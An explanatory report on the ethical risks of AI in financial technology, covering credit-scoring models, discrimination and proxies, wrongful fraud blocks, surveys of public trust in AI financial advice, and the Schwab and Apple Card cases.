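# Ethical risks of AI in financial technology, and why people, groups and governments distrust it

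## How AI is used in finance, and what it means to distrust it

Financial technology, or fintech, covers firms and products that deliver lending, payments, advice or insurance mainly through software. The industry used artificial intelligence (AI) long before chatbots. Lenders have scored borrowers with statistical programs for decades. Banks now also screen payments for fraud and answer customers with machine-learning systems, which learn patterns from past records instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Many have added language models, which are trained on text and answer in text, and some have added AI agents, which are language models that can also take actions such as placing a trade or sending a payment.

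These systems raise ethical questions because they help determine who gets a loan and at what price, and whether a payment goes through, while the people affected can rarely see how they work.

### From an application to a price

A credit model is a statistical or machine-learning program that predicts whether a borrower will repay. To build one, the lender starts with records of past loans, which show what it knew when each customer applied (income, existing debts, missed payments) and how the loan ended. The lender then picks a target, such as "fell three months behind within two years", and fits a formula that links the application data to the target. The traditional formula is logistic regression. It multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w*, adds the results and a constant *w*₀ to get *z* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …, and converts *z* into a probability of default, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

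A lender can use simple arithmetic to turn the probability of default, *p*, into a decision. In an invented example, a lender makes a one-year loan of $1,000, pays 5% for the money, and recovers 40% of the loan if the borrower defaults. To break even, the lender needs an interest rate *r* such that (1 − *p*)(1 + *r*) + 0.4*p* = 1.05. A borrower with a 2% chance of default pays about 6.3%, one with a 10% chance pays 12.2%, and one with a 25% chance pays 26.7%. If the law or the lender's own policy caps the rate at 20%, the highest acceptable *p* is 18.75%, and the lender refuses everyone above it. Because approval and price both depend on the same estimate, an error in it does the most harm to people near the cut-off.

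A lender has repayment records only for the loans it made. A model trained on those records therefore has little information about applicants who resemble the people the lender refused in the past.

Machine learning lets lenders score credit with decision trees instead of a weighted sum. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the applicant, and a common method adds up hundreds of small trees, each correcting the errors left by those before it. Such a model can pick up combinations that a weighted sum misses. For example, a high card balance may signal trouble for someone whose income has just fallen but not for someone who clears it every month. The drawback is that nobody can read the reasons off a list of weights, so the lender needs separate tools to estimate how much each input contributed. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that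 European supervisors held workshops with 13 banks in 2025 and found tree-based models in both credit scoring and fraud detection, and neural networks (layered models that are even harder to read) mainly in fraud detection. None of the 13 banks let a model keep learning after deployment or used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, to score credit. *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), from the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, lists their reasons as development time, cost and trustworthiness.

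Lenders also began using alternative data, meaning information outside the usual credit file, which appeals to them because many people have little or no credit file. *On the Current and Emerging Challenges of Developing Fair and Ethical AI* (Kurshan, Chen and colleagues, 2021), co-written by a researcher at the bank J.P. Morgan, collected reports of lenders that used social media profiles, the contents of text messages, activity-tracker data, and how fast and accurately an applicant types. Some fintech firms fed thousands of such inputs into one model.

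### How many firms use AI, and for what

More than 90% of the large banks supervised by the European Central Bank (ECB) use AI tools, and 85% use generative AI, according to the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026). A year earlier, the European Banking Authority found that 92% of EU banks used AI. Its fact sheet, *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025), lists credit scoring, fraud and money-laundering checks, customer profiling, risk modelling and customer support among the uses.

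The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers and markets, published their latest survey on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 86% of the 196 firms that answered use AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators warned that different firms answered each time, so these figures don't measure the rise precisely. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites another survey, from early 2025, in which only 21% of finance and real-estate firms had adopted AI. Small firms adopt AI far less often than large ones, and the regulators' survey probably covered larger firms.

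Most AI in finance never makes a decision about a customer. In *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026), operations and IT account for about 31% of the systems that UK firms reported, and no other area accounts for more than 11%. Firms rated only 7% of their systems as highly material, though the number of such systems has grown since 2024. Worldwide use is similar. In the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026), process automation is the most common use at pilot stage or beyond, at 79% of the firms surveyed. Customer support is the most common customer-facing use, at 74%.

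AI agents have spread quickly, but within narrow limits. DIGIT reported that 80% of the 105 UK firms that answered the full set of questions have deployed agents, but only 2% have agents that start and carry out actions with little human involvement. No more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers within the coming year.

### Unequal treatment, unequal results and stand-ins

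Discrimination is a long-standing concern in lending, and the law has specific terms for it. A protected group is a set of people defined by a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race or sex. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of that trait or a close stand-in for it. For example, a lender commits disparate treatment if it asks married women for a co-signer but never asks married men.

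Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group more than others, whatever the intent. US credit rules called the test for it the "effects test". Suppose a bank declines every mortgage under $100,000 because small loans earn little. In a city where homes in mostly Black districts sell for less than that, the bank turns away far more Black applicants than white ones, even though nobody there considers race.

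A proxy is an input that predicts well mainly because it stands in for a protected trait. Suppose postcode predicts default in a segregated town. If it predicts almost nothing when an analyst compares people within each racial group, it was a proxy for race. Income also differs between racial groups, but it usually still predicts default within each one, so it is not a proxy in this sense, even if using it produces a disparate impact. Deleting race and sex from the data does not solve the problem, because a model with thousands of inputs can reconstruct a deleted trait from the others. Kurshan and colleagues describe digital footprints as a gateway to age, race, gender, marital status and disability.

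Even a lender that wants to be fair has to choose what fairness means. In an invented example, two groups each have 1,000 borrowers, of whom 100 in group A and 200 in group B would default. A model catches 60% of the defaulters in each group, and in each group half of the people it marks as bad risks would default. The model treats the groups equally by those two measures, but the lender refuses 60 of the 900 good borrowers in group A (6.7%) and 120 of the 800 in group B (15%). When default rates differ, no imperfect model can equalise all three measures, so someone has to decide which inequality to accept, usually before any customers apply.

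### Problems that exist before the harm does

That choice is an example of a latent ethical problem, one that exists in the data, the target or the incentives before any harm shows. The data may come from years when loan officers discriminated. The target may be wrong. For example, if a lender trains its model to predict revenue, including late fees, the model will end up favouring people who struggle to pay. The incentives may also be wrong, because a firm that gains from an error has little reason to look for it. Kurshan and colleagues trace bias to almost every stage of a model, from defining the problem, to choosing inputs and thresholds, to using the model, where younger and older customers behave differently in the same banking app.

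The kinds of problem that recur in finance are these:

- unequal outcomes between groups of people;
- decisions that nobody explains to the person affected;
- collection of more data than the service needs;
- conflicts of interest, as when an advice tool ranks funds by the commission they pay;
- unclear responsibility, when a bank runs a system that another company built;
- errors repeated at scale, since one faulty model makes the same mistake with every customer it scores.

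Ordinary checks often miss ethical risks. Kurshan and colleagues noted in 2021 that banks focused their ethical reviews on models that the law already regulated, and that development teams had little access to the databases their data came from. DIGIT reported that in the 2026 UK survey, 94% of the firms that answered in full had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

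Banks also differ in how well they can explain their AI systems. Most of the 13 banks in the ECB workshops said they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions. Some could name the main risk factors but could not describe the decision process, and the banks did not agree on what counts as an explanation. They often automated decisions on small retail loans. For other credit decisions they kept a "human in the loop", which at some banks meant only that an employee would explain the decision if the customer asked. The ECB did not audit the banks' accounts, so their claims to explain decisions in detail are weaker evidence than the limits they admitted.

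Responsibility becomes less clear when firms buy their AI. Wraight reported that outside suppliers provide 39% of the AI systems in UK finance and 53% of the highly material ones. Only 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems built in-house, and 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts instead. British rules leave the regulated firm responsible for managing the risk, so a customer may have to complain to a bank that is responsible for a system it does not understand. When firms share a supplier, one fault can also affect many of them at once. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, warned that "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system".

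### Wrongly blocked payments

Errors at scale are easiest to see in fraud detection, where a small error rate applies to an enormous number of payments. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent. A detector catches 90% of the frauds, which is 900, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 payments, which is 9,990. Only about 8% of the 10,890 flagged payments are fraudulent, so the bank flags about eleven legitimate payments for every fraud it catches.

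The detector is nonetheless right about 99% of all payments. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a program that flagged nothing would be right about 99.9%. Most of the detector's flags are wrong because fraud is so rare. Even if the bank cut its false flags from 1% to 0.1% of honest payments, it would stop 999 honest payments and 900 fraudulent ones, so more than half of the stopped payments would still be honest. Because a detector looks for unusual payments, people who send money abroad or earn irregularly can expect more than their share of false flags. The bank sets the threshold for flagging a payment, and it may give its own fraud losses more weight than a customer's missed rent.

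Bank of America's handling of unemployment benefits during the Covid-19 pandemic shows how wrongful blocking harms people. The bank paid out benefits on prepaid cards for several US states. In July 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer finance, found that the bank had replaced proper investigation of suspected fraud with an automated filter that froze accounts. Many innocent people lost access to their benefits at the height of the pandemic and had little recourse. The bureau fined the bank $100 million, and a second regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined it $125 million. The filter used a simple set of flags, a cruder method than machine learning, so the case does not show how often modern detectors make mistakes. The harm came from freezing accounts automatically and giving people only a weak appeal process, and a better model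 would not fix either problem.

Newer systems may well make fewer mistakes. Banks in the ECB workshops reported higher accuracy, lower fraud losses and fewer false alarms, and said that human investigators follow up the alerts. They did not publish how many customers they had wrongly stopped, the figure that would settle the question. Secrecy about how these systems work has a real justification because, as Kurshan and colleagues explain, criminals who learn how a detector works quickly design attacks around it. But it also means that honest customers whose accounts are frozen are not told why.

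### Trust, trustworthiness and reasonable distrust

Trust is an attitude people have towards a system, and a system is trustworthy if it deserves that trust. People can trust a system more or less than it deserves. Under time pressure, they rely too heavily on automatic systems, a habit psychologists call automation bias, and they also reject systems that work well. A firm that raises trust by changing its advertising does not make its system more trustworthy.

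Some philosophers doubt that "trust" is the right word for machines. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar et al., 2025) sets out the argument: a friend who lets us down can betray us, but a car that breaks down cannot, so we merely rely on machines to probably work. In lending, the bank relies on the credit model and can check it against thousands of repaid and unrepaid loans. The applicant does not rely on the model; the bank applies it to her. So the bank may have good grounds for using the model while she has good grounds for distrusting it.

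Paaßen and colleagues use the example of an insurer that scores people's risk of future illness and uses the score to raise premiums or refuse cover. Independent agencies have certified that the system meets every requirement. The researchers argue that a customer may still reasonably distrust it because the company earns more when it overestimates risk, because she cannot see how the score works, or because a machine should never make so serious a decision. They criticise official checklists such as the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which require robustness, privacy, transparency and fairness. These checklists govern how engineers design and use a system, but they cannot change whose interests it serves.

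One objection is that such distrust could persist whatever the evidence. The authors hold that the customer's suspicion of the insurer's motive is justified even if the company does not in fact overcharge. That seems right for someone who cannot find out, but much less so once an outsider has compared the scores with what later happened and published the result. A person who distrusts and avoids every automated lender may also pay more elsewhere. The argument is strongest when the distrust is specific, so that a customer might trust a bank's software to spot a stolen card and still doubt that it should set her credit limit. Paaßen and colleagues allow for this, since they treat trust and distrust as attitudes that can coexist.

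Individuals, organised groups and governments can distrust the same system on the basis of different evidence. Governments can demand documents and carry out inspections. The ECB required every bank under its supervision to submit a plan by the end of October 2026 for handling risks from the most advanced AI models, and the UK Treasury has designated four cloud providers, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, for direct oversight. Consumer associations and civil-rights organisations cannot compel a bank to share its files, but they can gather complaints, commission tests and sue.

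Individuals usually know only their own case. A woman refused a loan cannot tell from her refusal letter whether the lender turns down women more often than men, and a man whose payment fails cannot tell whether he was unlucky or the detector regularly stops people like him. Their distrust is based on experience, hearsay and their general opinion of banks, and pollsters such as Gallup have begun to measure it.

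## Gallup's 2026 survey: who trusts AI with money, and who uses it anyway

In spring 2026, the polling company Gallup asked Americans where they had turned for financial guidance over the past year and how much confidence they had in each source. It ran the study with Edward Jones, a brokerage that sells advice through human advisers. *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (Morga, 2026), an Associated Press report on the results, described a mismatch between the sources people trust and the ones they use. Gallup's figures support a narrower claim about AI.

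### What Gallup asked and found

Between 20 March and 6 April, Gallup surveyed 5,075 US adults aged 21 and over online, drawn from a panel it recruits by random selection. The sample is therefore reasonably representative of the adult population. Edward Jones' *More than Half of Americans Report Ongoing Financial Stress and Strain* gives a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, and a wider one for subgroups. Gallup also surveyed 2,117 Canadians, but their online panel was not randomly selected, so the Canadian figures are weaker evidence.

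Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, Gallup's own account of the survey, reports that three-quarters of US adults had sought financial guidance from at least one source. Of those, 73% had done their own internet research, 35% had asked family, 32% had used a professional adviser and 18% had used AI tools such as ChatGPT or Claude. Gallup also asked all respondents, whether or not they had sought guidance, how much confidence they had in each source's expertise in managing money. For financial advisers, 79% had at least some confidence, including about a quarter who had a great deal. For AI, the figures were about 30% and 3%.

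The 18% is a share of the three-quarters of adults who sought guidance, so it equals about 13.5% of all adults. InvestmentNews' *Advisors, not algorithms, still drive financial fulfillment, says Edward Jones' David Chubak* (2026) incorrectly gave it as a share of all adults. The 32% who used an adviser likewise equals 24% of all adults.

On that common base, 30% of adults have some confidence in AI and 13.5% have used it for financial guidance. Kemp does not report how the AI users answered the confidence question. Nearly all of them could be among the 30%, so the survey does not show that people use AI they distrust. The gap between trust and use is wider for human advisers, whom 79% trust and 24% consulted.

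The results by generation show the same pattern. The Daily Upside's *Roughly 1 in 5 Financial Advice Seekers Are Turning to AI* gives the exact share of people who use AI in three of the generations, and Morga gives the share for Gen X.

| US generation | Used AI for guidance (share of those who sought any) | At least some confidence in AI (share of all adults) |
|---|---|---|
| Gen Z (the youngest) | 26% | 32% |
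| Millennials | 25% | 36% |
| Gen X | 16% | 27% |
| Baby boomers | 7% | 15% |

Generations with more confidence in AI use it more, apart from a small reversal between the two youngest. But confidence does not explain the whole age gap. 81% of Gen Z adults and 70% of baby boomers sought guidance, so about 21% of all Gen Z adults and 5% of all boomers used AI. Gen Z had two-thirds as many AI users as people confident in AI, while boomers had only one-third as many. Price is likely part of the remaining difference. Only 14% of Gen Z guidance-seekers had used a professional adviser, compared with 55% of boomers.

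The pattern was similar when Gallup grouped respondents by how secure and in control of their finances they felt. Among guidance-seekers in the most stressed group, 21% had used AI and 14% an adviser, compared with 15% and 60% in the most secure group. The people with the least room for a mistake were somewhat more likely to take guidance from AI, and far less likely to consult an adviser who could check it.

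Estimates of how many people use AI for money vary a good deal with the question. *Consumers Ask AI Twice* (2026), from the payments trade publisher PYMNTS, found that nearly one in four US consumers had done so over the past year. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that 48% of respondents had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in just the past three months. Those respondents came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and probably use new software more than most people do. Gallup's lower figure may also miss some use, because people who read the AI-written summary above Google's search results could well call that internet research.

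### Letting AI guard money, and letting it spend

Gallup asked about guidance, which a person can ignore. FIS, a company that sells software to banks, asked how people would feel about an AI assistant that acts. It surveyed 2,000 US adults online in September 2026 with the research firm Kantar. Randall (2026), in *Most Americans are OK with AI managing their money*, lists the shares who would be comfortable with each task:

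- flagging or freezing a suspicious charge without asking first: 57%
- paying a recurring bill that the customer had already approved: 55%
- sending money to another person or business: 47%
- opening a new savings account: 43%
- applying for a loan or credit card: 40%

Respondents' comfort seems to fall gradually as the assistant takes on new commitments for the customer, although Randall describes a sharp line between watching money and spending it. Paying a bill is spending, yet respondents were nearly as comfortable with it as with a fraud alert, presumably because they had approved the bill beforehand. Four in ten accept even the least popular task.

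Freezing suspicious charges, the task respondents favoured most, is riskier than people probably assume, because a fraud detector can easily stop more honest payments than fraudulent ones. Respondents seemed to want protection against that sort of error. Asked for their top three conditions for trusting an AI assistant with money, 58% chose a refund guarantee for mistakes and 56% chose a human who can review and override decisions.

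In the FIS survey, 37% said they were ready to hand day-to-day money management to an AI assistant and 49% said they were not. Readiness ranged from 61% among millennials to 3% among people aged 70 and over. FIS has a commercial interest in banks buying such assistants, and hardly anyone has used one, so respondents were judging a product they had to imagine. The wording of a question also affects the answers. In a survey of bank customers by the consultancy Deloitte, 83% said they would feel anxious about an AI agent acting on their finances without their approval. That is hard to reconcile with 57% approval for freezing a charge "without asking first", unless people judge a specific protective action quite differently from an unspecified one.

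The FCA, a British regulator, commissioned a consumer survey for a review of AI in retail finance by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) reports that about 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, close to Gallup's American figure. One in five were open to letting AI make decisions for them, and demand was strongest for debt advice, pensions and investments, where a wrong decision costs most. However, 24% said nothing would persuade them to use AI in financial services.

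Trust is much higher among young investors. The FCA surveyed 666 UK adults aged 18 to 40 who held investments or were considering buying some, and 56% said they trusted AI tools. Crowdfund Insider's *Younger UK Consumers Reportedly Trust AI More than Finfluencers and Media* compares that with 47% for television and radio, 46% for newspapers and 29% for social media influencers. People who invest at that age are a small and confident part of the public, so the 56% is consistent with the 26%.

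### What people say when they have an hour to talk

Polls seldom record the reasons for people's answers. *Keeping it Human*, a study of attitudes to AI in banking, looked for those reasons through five focus groups held in and near Newcastle, in northern England, between September and November 2019. The 23 participants were senior citizens, residents of a rural town, young professionals, international students and postgraduates. They discussed apps that coach people on spending and programs that sort loan applications by risk. They also brought up chatbots unprompted, mostly to complain about them.

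Participants liked speed, and most accepted algorithms in lending as long as a person made the final decision. They usually wanted this because they thought a program could not take unusual circumstances into account. One said a freelancer's last three months of income may look nothing like the year before. Another knew someone whose credit file contained a stranger's debts and doubted that a computer would ever have corrected the error. Several thought human bias was easier to deal with than a machine's because an applicant can ask for a different clerk.

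An international student disagreed that a human helps, arguing that the clerk only reads out what is on the screen, "just saying it maybe in a nicer way". His point is stronger now than in 2019, because at some banks in the ECB's workshops the human's only role is to explain the decision to customers who ask. He also said he would rather ask a machine an embarrassing question than ask a person.

The researchers concluded that the participants worried less about themselves than about society, and that they used services they disliked. A postgraduate loved her banking app but wondered whether it was "taking jobs off people". Others feared branch closures, the loss of the only conversation some elderly customers have in a week, and a generation that never learns to handle money because apps do it for them. The researchers inferred that a bank cannot judge public acceptance by its customer numbers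 and should seek a social licence, meaning continuing acceptance by the people it affects.

The transcripts support the second conclusion better than the first. Many of the complaints were personal, such as that a chatbot hadn't solved the participant's problem or that an algorithm would misjudge their income, but the study doesn't report which kind of complaint came up more often. The researchers acknowledge that their 23 participants, 17 of them women and 39% of them students, cannot represent the public. The groups also met three years before ChatGPT, when a bank's chatbot was little more than a phone menu. The complaint that chatbots cannot understand unusual questions is now out of date, but the worry about jobs still applies.

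One participant said he would be happy with a money coach from the government or a body like Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free advice. But he thought it would be "a lot murkier" if a bank ran the coach and it told him he would save £100 by buying one of the bank's products. His concern was who the coach works for rather than how clever it is. Gallup asked only about expertise, so its results might not capture a suspicion like his.

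### How good the advice is

Which?, the UK consumer association, tested six AI tools in September 2025. It asked them 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. Its specialists scored the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included warning users to consult a professional. Overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity.

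The researchers put a deliberate error in one question, asking how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance". The allowance for an ISA, a tax-free British savings account, was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both missed the error and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules.

In summer 2026, Which? tested the free versions of five tools again, this time with 15 questions on personal finance only. The accuracy column shows the average mark for that criterion.

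| Tool | 2025 overall (40 questions, four subjects) | 2026 overall (15 money questions) | 2026 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% | 66% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% | 61% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% | 58% |

Which? gave each answer up to 20 points for accuracy, so a mark of 58% is an average score, not the share of answers that were correct. Because the questions and criteria changed between the two tests, the overall scores do not show whether the tools got worse. Perplexity went from first place to joint last, so neither ranking is a reliable guide to choosing a chatbot. Google objected that 15 questions are too few to be representative. OpenAI said its own tests of ChatGPT with web search switched on gave different results. Which? published no score for a human adviser or an ordinary web search on the same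 questions, so nobody can tell from its tests whether a person who avoids chatbots does better.

The individual mistakes are more informative than the scores. The tools did well on stable, well-documented matters, such as equity release (borrowing against a home's value in later life), but badly on facts that change. ChatGPT recommended a savings product that does not exist and sent people with lost pensions to a service that had closed. Copilot and Google gave capital gains tax rates that had ended in October 2024. When a question didn't mention Britain, several answers followed American rules, which could mislead travel insurance customers about which illnesses to declare. Better search may well fix much of this, and Which? acknowledges that many of the faults may be fixed.

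Choukhmane and colleagues tested whether a person who followed a chatbot's advice for a lifetime would end up better off. They asked 1,000 US adults to write messages to an AI adviser describing their finances and asking how much to spend and how to invest, and kept 952 after quality checks. They then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89, with wages, job losses and market returns drawn to resemble US history. For each year of each life, they took a real message from someone of similar age, income and employment status and replaced its figures with the simulated person's. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered the message, and a smaller model turned the answer into dollar amounts.

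In one example, a simulated 26-year-old earns $68,810 before tax and has $24,380 saved. The case is based on a real message from someone who wanted to go out more without harming their savings. GPT-5.2 suggested an emergency fund, automatic investing of 15% to 25% of pay and a separate account for fun. The second model turned that advice into $44,378 of spending for the year, $5,400 added to bonds and $12,445 to broad share funds.

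The researchers judged the advice against life cycle theory, the economic theory of how people should save while they earn so that their spending stays steady over a lifetime. By that standard the advice was mostly good. Nearly all the simulated people had more than $10,000 saved by age 30, whereas many of the real respondents at every age had little. The simulated people held broad share funds instead of single stocks or crypto, and cut their shares gradually after about 45. The researchers had reason to fear that a chatbot built to please would simply endorse people's habits, but GPT-5.2 mostly did not. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

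GPT-5.2 was weaker on the details, where it relied on rules of thumb and round numbers. After a job loss, its advice led people to cut spending sharply even when they had savings for such an emergency. A more professional prompt, with full financial information and an instruction to act in the user's interest, corrected some of this, but few customers write such prompts.

The advice also differed by who was asking. Messages from men, from people with more financial knowledge and from people who had used AI for money before led to about 5% more wealth at age 60. MIT Sloan, the business school where three of the four researchers work, puts the loss from the difference in investment advice at roughly $50,000 for women and for the less financially literate. The researchers tested the cause by adding labels such as "I am a man" to messages that didn't reveal the writer's sex. About two-thirds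 of the gap in recommended share funds came from what men and women wrote, and the other third came from the label alone. The same message got a more cautious answer when a woman seemed to have written it. A lender that did this would be committing disparate treatment. Labels for race made almost no difference.

This study unrealistically assumes that people follow the advice every year for 68 years. It also scores the principles behind the advice rather than the accuracy of its facts, so an answer could quote an outdated tax rate and still score well. Together with the Which? tests, the study suggests that chatbots give sound general advice but unreliable details.

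Under the rules for human advisers, an investment is suitable only if the client is both willing and able to bear the risk. *One Size Fits None* (2026) also found that the language models it tested relied mainly on one fact about the client and largely neglected age, income, time horizon and the need for ready cash. A 60-year-old who likes risk but will need the money in two years is willing but unable to bear it, so a chatbot that follows her preference will give her bad advice that seems tailored to her. Choukhmane and colleagues did find that recommended shares fall with age, so models don't ignore age entirely. But they measured averages over many lives, which can hide bad advice to individual clients.

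The public's reservations about AI financial advice are reasonable when the answer depends on this year's rules, a particular country or a client's full circumstances. They are less reasonable for general principles, where the realistic alternative for most people is no advice. Human advisers are expensive, and Choukhmane and colleagues cite research in which advisers gave poor, self-interested or dishonest advice. Mills notes that only 9% of consumers in Britain use traditional advice.

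### Who answers for the advice

A US Certified Financial Planner has a fiduciary duty, a legal or professional obligation to put the client's interests first. In its notice of Morga's article, the body that certifies these planners argued that AI cannot fulfil that duty because it lacks a complete understanding of a person's finances. This argument is weak because a human adviser also knows only what the client discloses, and it comes from an organisation with planners to promote. A better argument is that a planner who betrays a client can lose a licence or a lawsuit. A chatbot faces neither penalty, and the company behind it has usually told users not to treat it as an adviser. OpenAI and Microsoft both said so in reply to Which?.

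US law places the duty on firms and people in the business of giving investment advice for pay, and exempts publishers that give every reader the same advice. A general chatbot that answers one person's question does not fit neatly into either group.

According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, the British regulator's rules do not cover general-purpose tools, but would probably cover a tool that a firm deploys specifically to give financial advice. Two people could therefore receive the same bad recommendation, and only the one who asked her bank's assistant could take the complaint to an official ombudsman. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, a law firm's commentary, says this also affects competition, because regulated firms have duties that AI companies with similar influence do not. Scottish Financial News'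 *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers* reports that Mills asked the regulator to consider within three to six months whether to extend its regulation to general-purpose models.

Many customers don't know which protections apply to financial advice from AI, so some of their trust in these tools rests on protections that don't exist. Only 40% of UK consumers in the FCA's research for Mills knew that they have no formal route to redress after acting on a general-purpose tool's advice. Among the young investors, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated and 32% mistakenly expected compensation if it went wrong, according to Financial Planning Today's *FCA finds young investors put their trust in AI*.

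### Schwab: a conflict of interest in the settings

A firm with a duty to its clients can still be tempted to break it. A clear example in automated advice is Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a robo-adviser that the US brokerage Charles Schwab launched in 2015. The program asks customers a few questions and then invests their money by fixed rules, without a language model. Schwab advertised that it charged no advisory fee, but it kept part of each portfolio in cash at its own bank, which lent the cash out at a higher rate than it paid customers and kept the difference.

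Holding cash for a long time is expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer invests $100,000 for 20 years, with shares and bonds earning 6% a year and cash earning 0.5%. Fully invested, the money grows to about $321,000. If a tenth of it is always in cash, the yearly return falls to 5.45% and the total to about $289,000. That is roughly $32,000 less, a cost the customer never sees as a fee.

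Some of that would be reasonable in exchange for lower risk, and a firm can honestly recommend cash for that reason. But the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, had evidence that Schwab could not rely on this defence. In a June 2022 order, it found that Schwab had told customers from 2015 to 2018 that a disciplined method set the cash level to seek the best returns, even though Schwab's own analysis showed that under most market conditions the cash would earn customers less for the same risk. Three Schwab companies agreed to pay $52 million in repaid gains with interest and a $135 million penalty, a total of $187 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

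The program gave every customer the portfolio that its rules called for, so a test of its accuracy would have found nothing wrong. The conflict of interest lay in one setting, the share of cash, which a customer could see on her statement without any way of knowing why it was so high. The insurance customer whom Paaßen and colleagues imagined, who distrusts a certified system because the company earns more from its errors, would have been right to distrust this one. Proving the conflict took a regulator with the power to read internal documents, and the regulator could act because Schwab was a registered adviser with duties to its clients.

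Chatbots show early signs of a similar pull. When Which? asked Copilot for tips on selling a home quickly, the answer included a paid advertisement for a firm that buys homes for cash, often below the market price. In the 2025 test, ChatGPT and Perplexity listed tax-refund companies that charge high fees next to the free government service. Choukhmane and colleagues found that 7% of GPT-5.2's answers mentioned the fund company Vanguard, although fewer than 3% of the people asking had named any specific fund or share. None of this proves that anyone paid to influence the advice, and independent experts also often recommend Vanguard's cheap funds. But Mills expects that whoever controls the assistant may influence which products customers see and in what order, and outsiders would find a biased ranking harder to spot than Schwab's cash allocation.

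### Why trust is a poor guide to use

People can use a source without much confidence in it when they ask little of it. They can check a definition of an index fund in a minute, but not whether AI would manage their savings well. Gallup's question about expertise in managing money was closer to asking whether people would hand over their savings, while much everyday use is more like looking up a definition. The FCA's research for Mills found that most people who use AI for financial matters check its answers against other sources. FStech's *Young investors trust AI despite gaps in regulatory understanding, warns FCA* reports that 73% of the young investors surveyed knew AI can give inaccurate information, but 38% thought it fine to invest on AI's output alone. This suggests that fewer people check AI's answers than know they should.

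Using AI can also build trust in it. In a Which? survey of 4,189 UK adults in September 2025, 47% of those who searched the web with AI trusted the results to a great or reasonable extent, compared with 65% of frequent users. People who trust AI may use it more, or a run of plausible answers may lead them to trust it, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. If use does build trust, low trust today doesn't reliably predict what people will accept in a few years, and higher trust later would be weak evidence that the tools had become more trustworthy.

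These findings cover AI tools that people choose to use. A credit card applicant does not choose the model that scores her, so her application is not evidence of whether she trusts it. She also receives no answer from the model that she could check.

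## Apple Card: a charge of sex discrimination that investigators did not uphold

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, a credit card, in August 2019. People could apply on an iPhone and start spending within minutes. Apple advertised the card as "created by Apple, not a bank", but Goldman set the credit policy, decided each customer's limit and managed customer service. Three months later a customer publicly accused the two companies of sexism.

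### The complaint

On 7 November 2019 David Heinemeier Hansson, a software entrepreneur, wrote on Twitter that Goldman had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where most of what either spouse earns legally belongs to both. She also had the higher credit score, according to DP Tribune's *New York’s Department of Financial Services says Apple Card program didn’t violate*. Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, replied that his limit was ten times his wife's, although they had no separate accounts or assets. PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner* quotes his complaint that it was "hard to get to a human for a correction".

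Hansson also complained that customer service could not explain the gap or the algorithm behind it. US law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, but Goldman had approved his wife at a low limit, so it did not have to explain. Goldman's state regulator, the New York State Department of Financial Services, concluded in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) that the bank had rushed to meet a launch date and seemed unprepared for results that would surprise people. New customers had to wait six months before they could ask for a higher limit.

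Within days Goldman re-examined the files, raised both wives' limits to match their husbands' and dropped the six-month wait. A bank facing so much publicity might have raised even correct limits, so the increases don't prove the original limits were wrong.

### What the New York investigators found

The department reviewed several thousand pages of records and interviewed applicants who had complained. It found no disparate treatment, because no policy gave women lower limits and nothing suggested that the bank judged women and men by different standards. To test for disparate impact, it analysed Goldman's decisions on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, made between the card's launch and the first complaints.

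The department used regression, which compares people who are alike in the characteristics the analyst includes. In simplified form, the analyst fits a formula such as

limit = *a* + *b* × (1 for a woman, 0 for a man) + *c*₁ × income + *c*₂ × credit score + …

Here *b* is the estimated difference between a woman's credit limit and a man's when their incomes, scores and other listed characteristics match. The department concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It also asked Goldman to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the department of discrimination. In every case the bank named the factors, such as debts, income or missed payments, and the department found none of them unlawful.

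The finding deserves some weight because the same examiners had found improper lending practices at other institutions the year before. But the department did not publish the list of characteristics it held equal or the value of *b*, so outsiders cannot check the result.
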